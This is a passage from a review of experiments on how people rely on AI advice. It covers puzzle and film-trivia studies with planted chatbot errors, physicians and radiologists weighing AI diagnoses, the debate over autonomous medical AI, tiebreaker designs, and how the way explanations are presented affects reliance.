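| Study 3, rewards and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |

The time limit cut accuracy on the baseline puzzle from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent. People followed right advice less often under the limit but did not follow wrong advice more often, although the change in the gap between the two rates was not statistically significant. People in a hurry could not tell good advice from bad, and people with unlimited time did only slightly better. This is what we would expect if users have no idea where a chatbot is reliable.

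Shaw and Nave found that, under a time limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3 per cent of the puzzles when it was right but only 12.1 per cent when it was wrong. People who used it at most once solved 34.0 per cent when it was right. In the pooled data, correct advice raised scores but did not reduce the effect of the time limit, which lowered scores by 13.5 points both without the AI and when the AI was right. Shaw and Nave's description of correct advice as a "buffer" against time pressure is therefore generous.

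Rewards and feedback had a more useful effect. People rejected 42.3 per cent of wrong answers instead of 20.0 per cent, but only 7.8 per cent of right ones instead of 12.4 per cent, so they had become better judges and not just more suspicious. The break-even formula, applied to each group's accuracy on the baseline puzzle, implies that checking would have been worthwhile with an AI up to about 54 per cent accurate in the control group and about 91 per cent in the rewarded group.

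The rewarded group still followed more than half of the wrong answers. They solved 45.5 per cent of the puzzles when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2 per cent on the baseline puzzle. Shaw and Nave introduced the money and the feedback together, so the study does not show which of them helped. Money gives people a motive to check the chatbot's answers, and feedback also shows them how often it has been wrong.

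Study 3 recorded confidence after each puzzle. People were more confident with the chatbot available (82.2 against 77.5), and about equally confident whether the chatbot was right or wrong. Still, ten extra points of confidence went with 22 per cent higher odds of a right answer.

In the pooled data, wrong advice did more damage to people who said they trusted AI, and less to those who enjoy hard thinking or scored well on a two-minute intelligence test. In Study 1, people one standard deviation higher in trust had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer, and people one standard deviation higher in intelligence had about a quarter of the odds.

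These patterns are hard to interpret. People filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so relying on the chatbot may have influenced the trust they reported. People who are good at puzzles will spot more wrong answers, whoever gives them. In Study 2, neither intelligence nor enjoyment of thinking predicted whether people followed the advice.

### Giving up "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave scored answers as right or wrong, but people can also suspend judgement. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments to test whether AI advice makes people less willing to do so. They asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle or a character's hairstyle, and let them decline to answer.

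The researchers chose details that online text seldom mentions, so that a language model would have to guess. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always guessed wrong. One question asked what Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The answer is a blue Toyota Aygo, but the model suggested a Fiat 500, a Fiat 600 and an Alfa Romeo, and one reply also named the wrong actress. Newer models such as GPT-5.5 often got the other questions right, so the results don't show how accurate chatbots are in general.

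People could query the model live in the first experiment, but in the others they saw one of three recorded replies to each question. In Studies 2 to 4, some people won 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither won nor lost money if they declined.

| | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
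| Study 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Study 2, no stakes | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, stakes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no stakes | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, stakes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no stakes | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, stakes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With the AI available, people almost stopped saying they didn't know. In Study 3 without stakes, wrong answers rose from about 40 per cent of all questions to 88 per cent. People answered more questions but got fewer right, so the AI must also have replaced some right answers with wrong ones. Average confidence in Study 2 rose from 29.6 to 75.9 without stakes, and from 37.7 to 73.5 with them.

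The scores with AI may even overstate how well people did. One of the 18 recorded replies, a green turtle, matched an accepted answer, and another, a white football kit with blue trim, partly matched an accepted answer. Someone who copied every reply would therefore have scored about 6 per cent, or 11 per cent if both counted. Without stakes, people with AI scored between 7 and 11 per cent, so they can rarely have rejected a wrong reply and found the right answer.

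Before collecting the data for Studies 2 to 4, Marcoccia and colleagues registered a prediction that stakes would make people decline to answer more often, but less so when they had the AI. This interaction did not appear in any of the three studies. In Study 3, stakes raised the share of declined questions by 9 points without the AI and by 6 points with it, a difference well within chance. People with the AI responded to the penalty about as much as everyone else, but they declined far less often when there were no stakes. In Study 2, which mentioned the payment rule only once, stakes did not significantly change how often people declined.

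Stakes changed how people used the AI. In Study 3 they asked for its advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and gave more correct answers. But at the rates in the table, someone with the AI would still lose about 36 cents over six questions, compared with about 3 cents for someone without it.

In Study 4, the AI's reply appeared automatically beside every question, much as AI summaries appear above search results. People declined as rarely as before. The effect therefore doesn't depend on people choosing to consult the AI, and it can't be explained by unsure people being the ones who ask.

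### A month of mostly right advice

These experiments each took place in one sitting, so they cannot show whether people learn to judge better with practice. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for four weeks as they tried to tell real news pictures and headlines from fabricated ones. Unlike the other experimenters, this MIT Media Lab team wanted the chatbot to be right, so they gave it web search and removed the six of 55 items it misjudged.

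In each of three sessions, people judged four items alone, discussed them with the chatbot, which argued for the correct answer, and judged them again. They then judged new items without help. People who had started out wrong changed their minds in 81 per cent of conversations and rejected good advice in the rest. People who had started out right kept their answers in 99 per cent. Overall, the conversations raised accuracy by 21 percentage points.

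The benefit did not carry over to new items. Accuracy on the unaided test after the chat was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, and nearly all of the decline was on fabricated items. Both tests followed a conversation with the chatbot, although MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes the decline as a fall from before the study started. Scores at the start of each session are a better guide to lasting skill, and they fell by 6.8 points, which was not statistically significant.

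Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence or fatigue explains at least part of the sharper fall. They had no comparison group that took the same tests without a chatbot, so boredom could also have contributed. The study is therefore only weak evidence that the chatbot damaged people's judgement, but it gives good reason to doubt that the chatbot improved it. Similarly, in the team's earlier experiment with 80 people, *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (2025), accuracy rose from about 60 to 90 per cent with the chatbot and returned to 60 per cent on new items without it. According to MIT News, about a quarter of the people in the month-long study still felt that they were getting better.

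### Is it reasonable to expect the chatbot to be right?

The main objection to experiments with planted errors is that participants have good reason to trust the chatbot. Someone who has received good answers to hundreds of simple questions can reasonably expect another, and a current chatbot would rarely miss the bat-and-ball puzzle. Shaw and Nave's participants also used a chatbot that was part of a university's survey, and nobody had told them it would mislead them. Tampering with a calculator could produce similar results, but that wouldn't show that people are foolish to use calculators.

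Shaw and Nave accept part of this. They write that surrender "is not inherently irrational" and that deferring to a better system can be the best policy. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), Nave added that surrendering makes sense when the AI is right, as it often is. But they reply that the puzzles take very little effort to check, and that people in Study 3 still followed most of the chatbot's wrong answers even though feedback exposed its errors.

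Suppose a participant is 90 per cent sure that the chatbot is right 95 per cent of the time, and otherwise thinks it is right only half the time. After feedback exposes one error, she should be only 47 per cent sure that it is reliable, and after two in a row 8 per cent. She would then do better to rely on her own reasoning, since people in the rewarded group solved 64 per cent of the baseline puzzles. However, each person saw at most six AI answers, and the follow rate of 57.7 per cent includes errors that came before any feedback had exposed the chatbot, so only some of the people who followed wrong answers were slow to learn from feedback.

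Marcoccia and colleagues reply that their AI was usually wrong, so participants who gave its answer instead of "I don't know" cannot have been delegating sensibly. This reply confuses what the experimenters knew with what the participants knew. A person who believes that a chatbot is reliable about films has good reason to repeat its answer.

Their results with money at stake make a better reply. If people were convinced that the AI was right, they should have consulted it at least as often when money depended on the answer. They consulted it less and got more answers right. Some may have looked the answers up elsewhere, which the researchers did not record, but that also suggests doubt about the chatbot. So at least some people had doubts that they didn't act on when no money depended on the answer.

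The objection does hold against one reading of the results, that a follow rate of 80 per cent on wrong answers means people go wrong 80 per cent of the time. If someone consults a chatbot 1,000 times and it is right 95 per cent of the time, at that rate they would accept about 40 of its 50 wrong answers, or more if rare errors make them less watchful.

The objection does not account for the missed checks or the misplaced confidence. Expecting chatbots to be right in general doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular answer is right, whereas adding two prices would have helped. Knowing that a system can fail doesn't seem to be enough either, since Skitka's students knew this about their monitoring aid and still followed most of its wrong instructions.

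These experiments don't show how people behave with a chatbot that makes occasional mistakes. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, and Marcoccia and colleagues' was almost always wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that participants might say "I don't know" more often if the advice were usually correct. Experimenters could test this by varying the chatbot's accuracy between 50 and 95 per cent and telling some participants how accurate it was.

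### Surrender, offloading and ordinary advice

Shaw and Nave distinguish cognitive surrender from cognitive offloading, in which a person gives a tool a defined task, such as multiplying numbers or planning a route, but keeps control of the judgement. They classified every case in which someone consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. The person followed the chatbot in 73.2 per cent of these cases, which the researchers counted as surrender, and rejected it and answered correctly in 19.7 per cent, which they counted as offloading. In the remaining 7.1 per cent, the person rejected it and was still wrong.

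These labels describe results, not thinking. Someone who works through the puzzle, makes the tempting mistake and then sees the chatbot agree with her counts as having surrendered, while someone who copies a right answer without checking it isn't counted. "Offloading" is also an odd label for rejecting the chatbot's answer and solving the puzzle oneself. The 73.2 per cent is best read as a rate of over-reliance, however people arrived at their answers.

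Liu and colleagues come closer to observing the process because they logged 77 people's clicks and pasting. In one task, people ranked 15 items by their value for survival on the moon or in a desert. The researchers gave the chatbot a wrong ranking and instructions to defend it, for example by claiming that matches are crucial on the moon because oxygen is limited. Some of the people who relied on the chatbot most switched between the chat and the form three or four times in ten seconds, apparently copying one rank at a time. In a trip-planning task, people who relied on it heavily pasted text five or six times a minute, while others did so one to three times.

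Nine of the participants who relied heavily on the chatbot in the ranking task paused to question it. One question was "But there is no air on the moon?", and one participant reported that the chatbot had "convinced me" after a discussion. These people scrutinised the answer, but their mistake was to take their doubts back to the chatbot that had made the error. The logs can't prove what anyone was thinking, and a 15-minute limit may have discouraged people from checking elsewhere, but the logs suggest that people can over-rely on a chatbot even after making a real effort.

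Researchers also disagree about whether surrender to a chatbot differs from taking advice from a person. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues, who defend a rival theory, predict no difference. Marcoccia and colleagues point to research in which people typically moved only about a third of the way towards someone else's advice, whereas their own participants yielded far more. But the comparison is loose, because people have less to defend when they face an obscure question and have no answer of their own.

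In the Capitol Forum interview, Shaw and Nave answered that AI is different because it is always available, takes almost no effort to use and covers every subject, while a doctor or lawyer covers one. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues had already called such differences a matter of degree, and because the experiments included no human adviser, there is no evidence of anything more. But a difference of degree can still matter if it means people defer many times a day instead of a few times a year. The critics also cite an experiment by Glickman and Sharot in which people absorbed more bias from an AI than from other people, which counts against the critics' own prediction.

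They also object that people increasingly meet AI as a filter on what they see, not as an adviser they choose to consult. Study 4 by Marcoccia and colleagues partly answers this objection, because participants received the advice without asking for it. But the advice still answered a question they knew they were facing, whereas a filter can also determine which questions occur to people.

In The Capitol Forum interview, Shaw suggested that offloading may gradually turn into surrender. Someone might get good results using a chatbot to write computer code, come to trust it, and then rely on it for questions about mental health, where it may be much less accurate. Experimenters could test this by making a chatbot right about one subject and wrong about another, and measuring how much people's trust in it on the first subject carries over to the second.

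## Experiments with professionals: too much trust or too little?

Most participants in the puzzle and quiz experiments were lay people, who lost a few cents at most for a wrong answer. Professionals often know enough to check an AI's answer, and their mistakes can hurt someone. Researchers have mostly tested doctors, whose diagnoses they can compare with an agreed answer.

### Planted errors in medical advice

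In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to judge the output critically. They could consult advice from GPT-4o alongside their usual reference sources. Half were offered the model's own advice, which was free of errors. The other half were offered advice in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases. About 70 per cent of each group chose to consult the chatbot, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

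Three physicians then scored each answer's list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. They did not know who had received which advice.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three cases | Raw gap (points) | Adjusted gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 | 14.0 |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 | 18.3 |

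The adjusted gaps come from a statistical model, so they differ from the gaps between the raw averages. They are also imprecise because there were so few physicians. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 14-point gap runs from 8.3 to 19.7 points.

Both averages include the three cases on which everyone received correct advice. If the planted errors affected only the other three, they lowered first-choice accuracy on those by about 29 points, twice the raw gap. But the comparison group had correct advice, so the gap combines the harm of wrong advice with the loss of correct advice. It includes physicians who would have missed a diagnosis on their own but made it with correct advice. A third group with no AI would separate the two effects.

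The trial also found some sign of under-reliance. Physicians with error-free advice still put the wrong diagnosis first in 9.5 per cent of cases, although they could have got the right one by asking the model.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that any wrong information would have this effect, including a colleague's. If they are right, the trial shows that bad advice misleads doctors, but it doesn't show automation bias. To test this, experimenters would need to give a control group the same wrong advice under a colleague's name. If accuracy fell less in that group, the difference would measure automation bias, and if it fell just as far, the fall could not be attributed to the advice coming from a machine.

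In an older experiment, reported in *Would Your Doctor Take AI's Advice?*, doctors doing a radiology task received accurate or inaccurate advice and were told it came from either an AI or a human expert. Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI. But their accuracy depended on whether the advice was right, regardless of its supposed source. After inaccurate advice, 27 per cent of radiologists and 41 per cent of less experienced doctors gave a wrong diagnosis.

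This result supports the objection. It is also another case in which reliance didn't match trust, because the radiologists followed advice they said they thought less of. But it doesn't show that chatbots are harmless, because the doctors only read a fixed piece of advice. The experiment can't show what happens when doctors can argue with the adviser, or how much more often they would consult a chatbot than a busy colleague.

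Experience helps professionals resist wrong AI advice, but only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Suggestions that supposedly came from an AI were right for the first ten mammograms, to establish its credibility, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. The review reports that when the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, however, reports an experiment in which physicians' accuracy held steady under wrong AI advice, even when a convincing explanation came with it.

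### A label that the patients' recoveries contradicted

A doctor who reads a wrong suggestion about one scan may be unable to tell that it is wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave 223 physicians the evidence to detect such errors. The physicians imagined treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. They saw 60 fictitious patients one at a time, and an AI had supposedly classified half as highly sensitive to the drug and half as barely sensitive. For each patient, the physicians decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient recovered.

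The labels made no difference to recovery rates in either experiment. In Experiment 1, with 105 physicians, 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it. In Experiment 2, with 118 physicians, 70 per cent recovered with or without it, so the drug had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

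| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Barely sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating, "barely sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

It was reasonable for physicians to follow the labels at first, but doing so left them with less evidence about the drug. The average physician in Experiment 1 left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show what happens without the drug. Experiment 2 had enough untreated "barely sensitive" patients for a comparison, since the average physician treated 11 of them and left 19 untreated. About 70 per cent of each group recovered, yet the physicians still rated the drug at 47.

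They may have judged the drug by how many treated patients recovered, without considering how many would have recovered anyway. The ratings for "highly sensitive" patients, close to 70, fit this explanation. People commonly make this mistake about causes even when no AI is involved. The label led to a second mistake, since the ratings for the two types of patients differed by about 20 points even though treated patients of both types recovered equally often.

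The objection to Qazi's trial applies here too. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in an earlier version with anonymous internet users, in which they did not describe the classification as an AI's. In Experiment 1, neither the physicians' attitudes to AI nor their opinion of this system's reliability predicted how often they gave the drug. The experiments are therefore good evidence that experts can fail to override a wrong classification, but weak evidence that they failed because it came from a machine.

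Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) calls the physicians' behaviour "professional laziness", which seems unfair. Remembering four recovery rates over 60 patients is hard, and medical training encourages doctors to follow tested classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Nobody told the physicians whether this classification had been tested, and Vinas and colleagues think they probably assumed it had. In practice, a doctor would also know far more about each patient.

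### Good advice that doctors left unused

An early trial with GPT-4 suggests the opposite. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) compared physicians who could use the model with physicians who had only conventional resources. Those with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent, barely more than the 74 per cent for those without it, while the model working alone had a median score of 92 per cent, as *AI Outperforms AI-Assisted Doctors in Diagnostic Reasoning* reports.

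That gap of 16 points doesn't strictly measure under-reliance, because some physicians may have rejected a right answer while others may have asked a narrow question and never seen one. Later trials were more encouraging. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites one that found a modest gain from GPT-4, and others that suggest larger gains when doctors have AI training or a workflow designed for collaboration with AI. The result of Goh and colleagues comes from doctors' first encounters with chatbots, and it would be a mistake to treat it as fixed.

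In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied how experts weigh advice by asking 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays, with or without an AI's estimate of the probability of disease, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI was an image classifier, not a chatbot. The researchers compared every reading with the pooled judgement of five chest specialists, and by that standard the AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists.

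Access to the AI did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy, although it moved their estimates about 18 per cent closer to the AI's. Their accuracy rose when the AI predicted with high confidence that a disease was absent and fell when its prediction was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out. Clinical history did improve their accuracy, so the radiologists could use information that the AI lacked.

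Agarwal and colleagues trace the problem to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. In the model that best fits their behaviour,

new odds of disease = (own odds)^0.88 × (strength of the AI's evidence)^0.26.

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the AI's output is when the disease is present than when it is absent. Ideally, both exponents would be 1, and the strength would reflect only information the radiologist did not already have.

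Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20 per cent, and the AI's output is ten times as likely if the patient has the disease as if the patient doesn't. If the output reflects something she missed, she should raise her estimate to about 71 per cent. If it reflects the same cloudy patch she has already taken into account, she should stay at 20. The formula puts her at about 35 per cent in both cases, which is far too low in the first and too high in the second. The size of her adjustment alone therefore doesn't show whether she trusted the AI too little or too much.

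Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless someone can correct these mistakes, it would usually be better to give a case to either the AI or a radiologist alone than to both together. The radiologists varied a lot, though, and 48 per cent of them did improve with the AI. In an interview for Krass's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (2025), Alex Moehring, one of the researchers, described fact-checkers who sometimes overrode an AI that gave a statement a 95 per cent chance of being true. The fact-checkers did this mainly because they overrated their own information, whereas the radiologists judged their own information about right but neglected the AI's.

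Two other research groups compared the two errors directly. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, asked 125 radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees to look for bleeding in 50 head CT cases. Rejecting correct advice reduced their accuracy more than accepting wrong advice. Rejecting correct advice was also associated with high uncertainty, which is odd because people who are unsure have the most to gain from a good adviser. The participants' average age was 28.5, so the result may apply more to junior doctors than to senior ones.

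Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, in *Calibrating Reliance*, pooled six experiments in which more than 300 medical professionals read knee scans, spinal X-rays, heart traces and endoscopy images. Each recorded a diagnosis, saw the AI's and could then change their own. When the two diagnoses differed, the professionals kept their own 72 per cent of the time. Keeping a wrong diagnosis was more common than giving up a right one, and the AI raised accuracy by only a few points. Committing to a diagnosis first may have made the professionals less willing to change it than they would be with a chatbot open while they worked.

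When an AI is usually right, under-reliance has more chances to do harm than over-reliance. In most of these experiments the AI was right about 80 per cent of the time, so there were four correct answers that people could reject for every wrong one they could accept. But a missed brain haemorrhage is worse than an unnecessary second scan, and both over-reliance and under-reliance can lead to either outcome.

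### Would patients do better without the doctor's corrections?

If experts often override good advice, their supervision could make an AI's decisions worse. The main evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments on people working with AI, at least 20 of them in medicine. According to the summary in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), combining people and AI improved results when people alone were better than the AI, but when the AI alone was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own.

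The meta-analysis compares each combination of human and AI with whichever of the two did better alone. If a doctor scores 70 per cent alone, an AI scores 90, and the two together score 80, the combination counts as a failure, although the doctor's patients are better off than before. AI advice tends to improve people's decisions, but the meta-analysis shows that it often improves them by less than handing the decision to the AI would.

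The break-even formula in the theory section predicts this pattern, since a person who is less accurate than the AI has to choose well which of its answers to replace. Suppose an AI is right 92 per cent of the time and a doctor working alone is right 74 per cent of the time. Her corrections help only if she rejects the AI's wrong answers more than about four times as readily as its right ones. That is demanding but possible, since Shaw and Nave's participants managed a ratio of 5.4 when they were paid for right answers and given feedback, though on much easier questions.

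In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that AI already surpasses doctors at taking histories, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatments and managing some chronic diseases. They say human correction is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance", since people tend to make a better system perform worse. They therefore reject the common view that doctors with AI will provide the best care and that AI alone will be medicine's "economy class". They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical work by 2030.

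Their evidence includes the scores of 92 and 76 per cent from Goh's trial. They also cite a comparison in which OpenAI's o3 model ranked the right diagnosis first in 60 per cent of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9 per cent of 302 of those cases. They suggest that doctors spoil good answers because of algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust a program's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. About three quarters of studies of algorithm aversion find it, most strongly among highly trained experts. They add that doctors who rely on AI may lose the skill to supervise it, as some endoscopists seem to have done.

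Critics have attacked the essay on several grounds, some much better than others. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, asked in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) whether anyone with chest pain would want "to be treated by an LLM". Many people would not, but their preference doesn't show whether a doctor or an LLM would diagnose them better.

The gap between test cases and patients is a more serious problem. Nearly all the evidence comes from written cases and simulations, as epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) notes, and exchanges between a model and its user often go wrong in real encounters. Somebody has also already selected the facts in a written case. A doctor who notices that a patient is hiding something, or who looks at the rash, contributes information that the AI already has in these tests. In Agarwal's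 experiment, that kind of information was what improved the radiologists' accuracy.

Sumant Ranji, a physician, sees a related reason for caution in medicine's long effort to improve the quality of care (Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*). Work on quality distinguishes the process of care, such as choosing the right test, from its outcome, such as whether the patient recovers, and the essay's evidence is mostly about process.

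epocrates also questions how Emanuel and his co-authors selected their evidence. They set aside a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT, but they rely on results from GPT-4 and o3, which newer models have also replaced. This criticism doesn't help the doctors much, since the newer models are stronger. But it does mean that nobody has measured how doctors' corrections affect the models now in use. Two of the four authors have a financial interest in the answer. Neal Khosla runs the AI clinic company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

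The essay's central inference is also weaker than it sounds. People have usually worsened the results of systems that outperform them, but this isn't inevitable, because the outcome depends on how well they can tell good answers from bad ones and on how the work is organised. Emanuel and his co-authors make an exception for radiology, where they think AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors.

A supervising doctor does not necessarily make AI safe. In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon et al. (2026) imagine an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be benign when an AI tool flags it as probably cancerous. If she accepts the warning, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to justify her decision in writing and is open to blame if the AI turns out to be right. She therefore has an incentive to defer to the AI even when she thinks it is wrong. They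 conclude that this supervision moves responsibility from developers to doctors without giving patients a reliable safeguard.

Evidence from real clinics is scarce. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers then trained a classifier to distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who did not, and it did little better than chance. They take this as compelling evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's assessments. The result is reassuring about copying, but it would look the same if the doctors had ignored good advice.

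### A second person as tiebreaker

A hospital could keep the AI's advice from a doctor instead of asking her to judge it. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a design in which a person and an AI decide each case independently. Their answer stands if they agree. Otherwise, a second person, who has not seen the AI's advice either, breaks the tie.

They tested it on ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. Dermatologists and endoscopists made some of the decisions, and lay people made others, such as judgments of news headlines and deepfake videos. For every case, the researchers paired people who had decided without AI and worked out what the tiebreaker design would have produced. They compared this with the answers of people who had received the AI's advice. The tiebreaker design was more accurate in all ten datasets, by an average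 of 4.45 percentage points.

The advantage came from the cases in which the first person and the AI disagreed.

| Share who end up right after a disagreement | AI is right (21% of all cases) | AI is wrong (13% of all cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Person who sees the AI's advice | 34% | 80% |
| Independent tiebreaker | 71% | 47% |

People who saw the advice mostly kept their own answer. This helped when the AI was wrong, but the AI was right more often. In every 100 cases, they disagreed with the AI on 34 and resolved about 17.5 of those correctly. The tiebreakers, who had no earlier answer to defend and did not know which side the AI was on, resolved about 21 correctly.

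Taking the AI's side in every disagreement would also resolve 21 correctly. On these averages, adding the second person is no more accurate than using the AI alone, as Emanuel and his co-authors would expect. But the results differed between tasks. Berger and colleagues report that the tiebreaker design narrowed the gap where people with advice did worse than the AI, and increased their lead where they already did better. The design also leaves a person responsible for every decision, which the law often requires.

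The design takes more work, because a second person has to review between 22 and 49 per cent of cases. Its accuracy also depends on that person's ability. When the first person was an average performer, a strong tiebreaker made the result 9.7 points more accurate than AI advice would have, and a weak one made it 3.3 points less accurate. Hospitals could therefore use their senior doctors only for disagreements. The design did badly at spotting fake hotel reviews when compared with an AI that showed its reasons, because people working alone were barely better than chance. Because the researchers recombined old decisions, they could not test whether people would take less care if they knew that someone else might settle the case.

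### How the same people make both errors

Berger and colleagues explain their results with signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise. Here the signal is a right answer from the AI. Two things determine how often a person follows right and wrong advice. Discrimination is the ability to tell them apart, and response bias is a general readiness to accept or reject advice, whatever its quality. With *R* and *W* again as the follow rates on right and wrong advice,

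discrimination = *z*(*R*) − *z*(*W*)

response bias = −½ × [*z*(*R*) + *z*(*W*)].

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. A discrimination of zero means the person follows right and wrong advice equally often. A positive response bias means she tends to reject advice, and a negative one means she tends to accept it.

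In the disagreements above, people followed 34 per cent of the right advice and 20 per cent of the wrong advice. These averages give a discrimination of about 0.43, which means people were poor at telling right advice from wrong, and a response bias of 0.63, which means they were reluctant to follow advice. The next table again has 21 disagreements per 100 cases where the AI is right and 13 where it is wrong, and varies only how the person responds to the advice.

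| Person | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant, as in the data | 34% | 20% | 13.9 | 2.6 | 16.5 |
| Neutral, same discrimination | 58% | 42% | 8.7 | 5.4 | 14.1 |
| Eager, same discrimination | 80% | 66% | 4.2 | 8.6 | 12.8 |
| Neutral, discrimination of 2 | 84% | 16% | 3.3 | 2.1 | 5.4 |

The first three people are equally bad at judging advice, but an experimenter would report under-reliance after testing the reluctant one and over-reliance after testing the eager one. Greater trust reduces total errors in this example because the AI is usually right, but it more than triples the number of wrong answers the person accepts. Getting better at telling right advice from wrong reduces both kinds of error.

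Shaw and Nave's puzzle solvers resemble the eager person. Their follow rates in Study 1 give a discrimination of about 0.62 and a response bias of −1.14. The comparison with Berger's participants is rough, because Shaw and Nave's rates include answers that people would have reached anyway, while Berger's include only cases where the advice contradicted them. Still, the two groups differ far more in their readiness to accept advice than in their ability to judge it.

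Someone's readiness to accept advice can also change with the situation. A doctor may defer to the AI on an unfamiliar disease but resist its advice after committing herself to a diagnosis, and she will make errors in both situations if she can't recognise the AI's mistakes. People also don't seem to adjust their readiness to their own ability. Berger and colleagues expected weaker performers to follow the AI more, because they had the most to gain from it, but found no systematic difference between weaker and stronger performers.

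Moehring suggested two remedies in the interview with Krass. One is to train people to combine probabilities, which he called a hard task. The other is to build AI tools that focus on what the person has not considered, even if this makes the tool less accurate on its own. A radiologist who knew that the AI's estimate left out everything she had seen on the X-ray could combine it with her own without counting the same cloudy patch twice.

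## Experiments on how answers are presented, and which changes reduce over-reliance

A chatbot's developers can present the same answer with reasons, links, a warning or nothing added. Changing the presentation is easier than training every user to judge advice, and researchers have tested many ways of doing it. The most useful changes widen the gap between how often people follow right answers and how often they follow wrong ones. Others only make people accept more or fewer answers, whether or not the answers are right.

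### Explanations make right and wrong answers more persuasive

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment that included the physicians in Columbia DBMI's report, whose accuracy held steady when they were given wrong advice. The experiment also tested 623 people without medical training. Each person judged whether each of 12 photographs of skin showed a melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole, both with and without an image classifier's answer on the screen. The classifier was right about ten photographs and wrong about two.

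Some people saw only the classifier's prediction and confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, a set of similar images, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, a language model that can process pictures. The table shows how much the AI changed people's accuracy, in percentage points.

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
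| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

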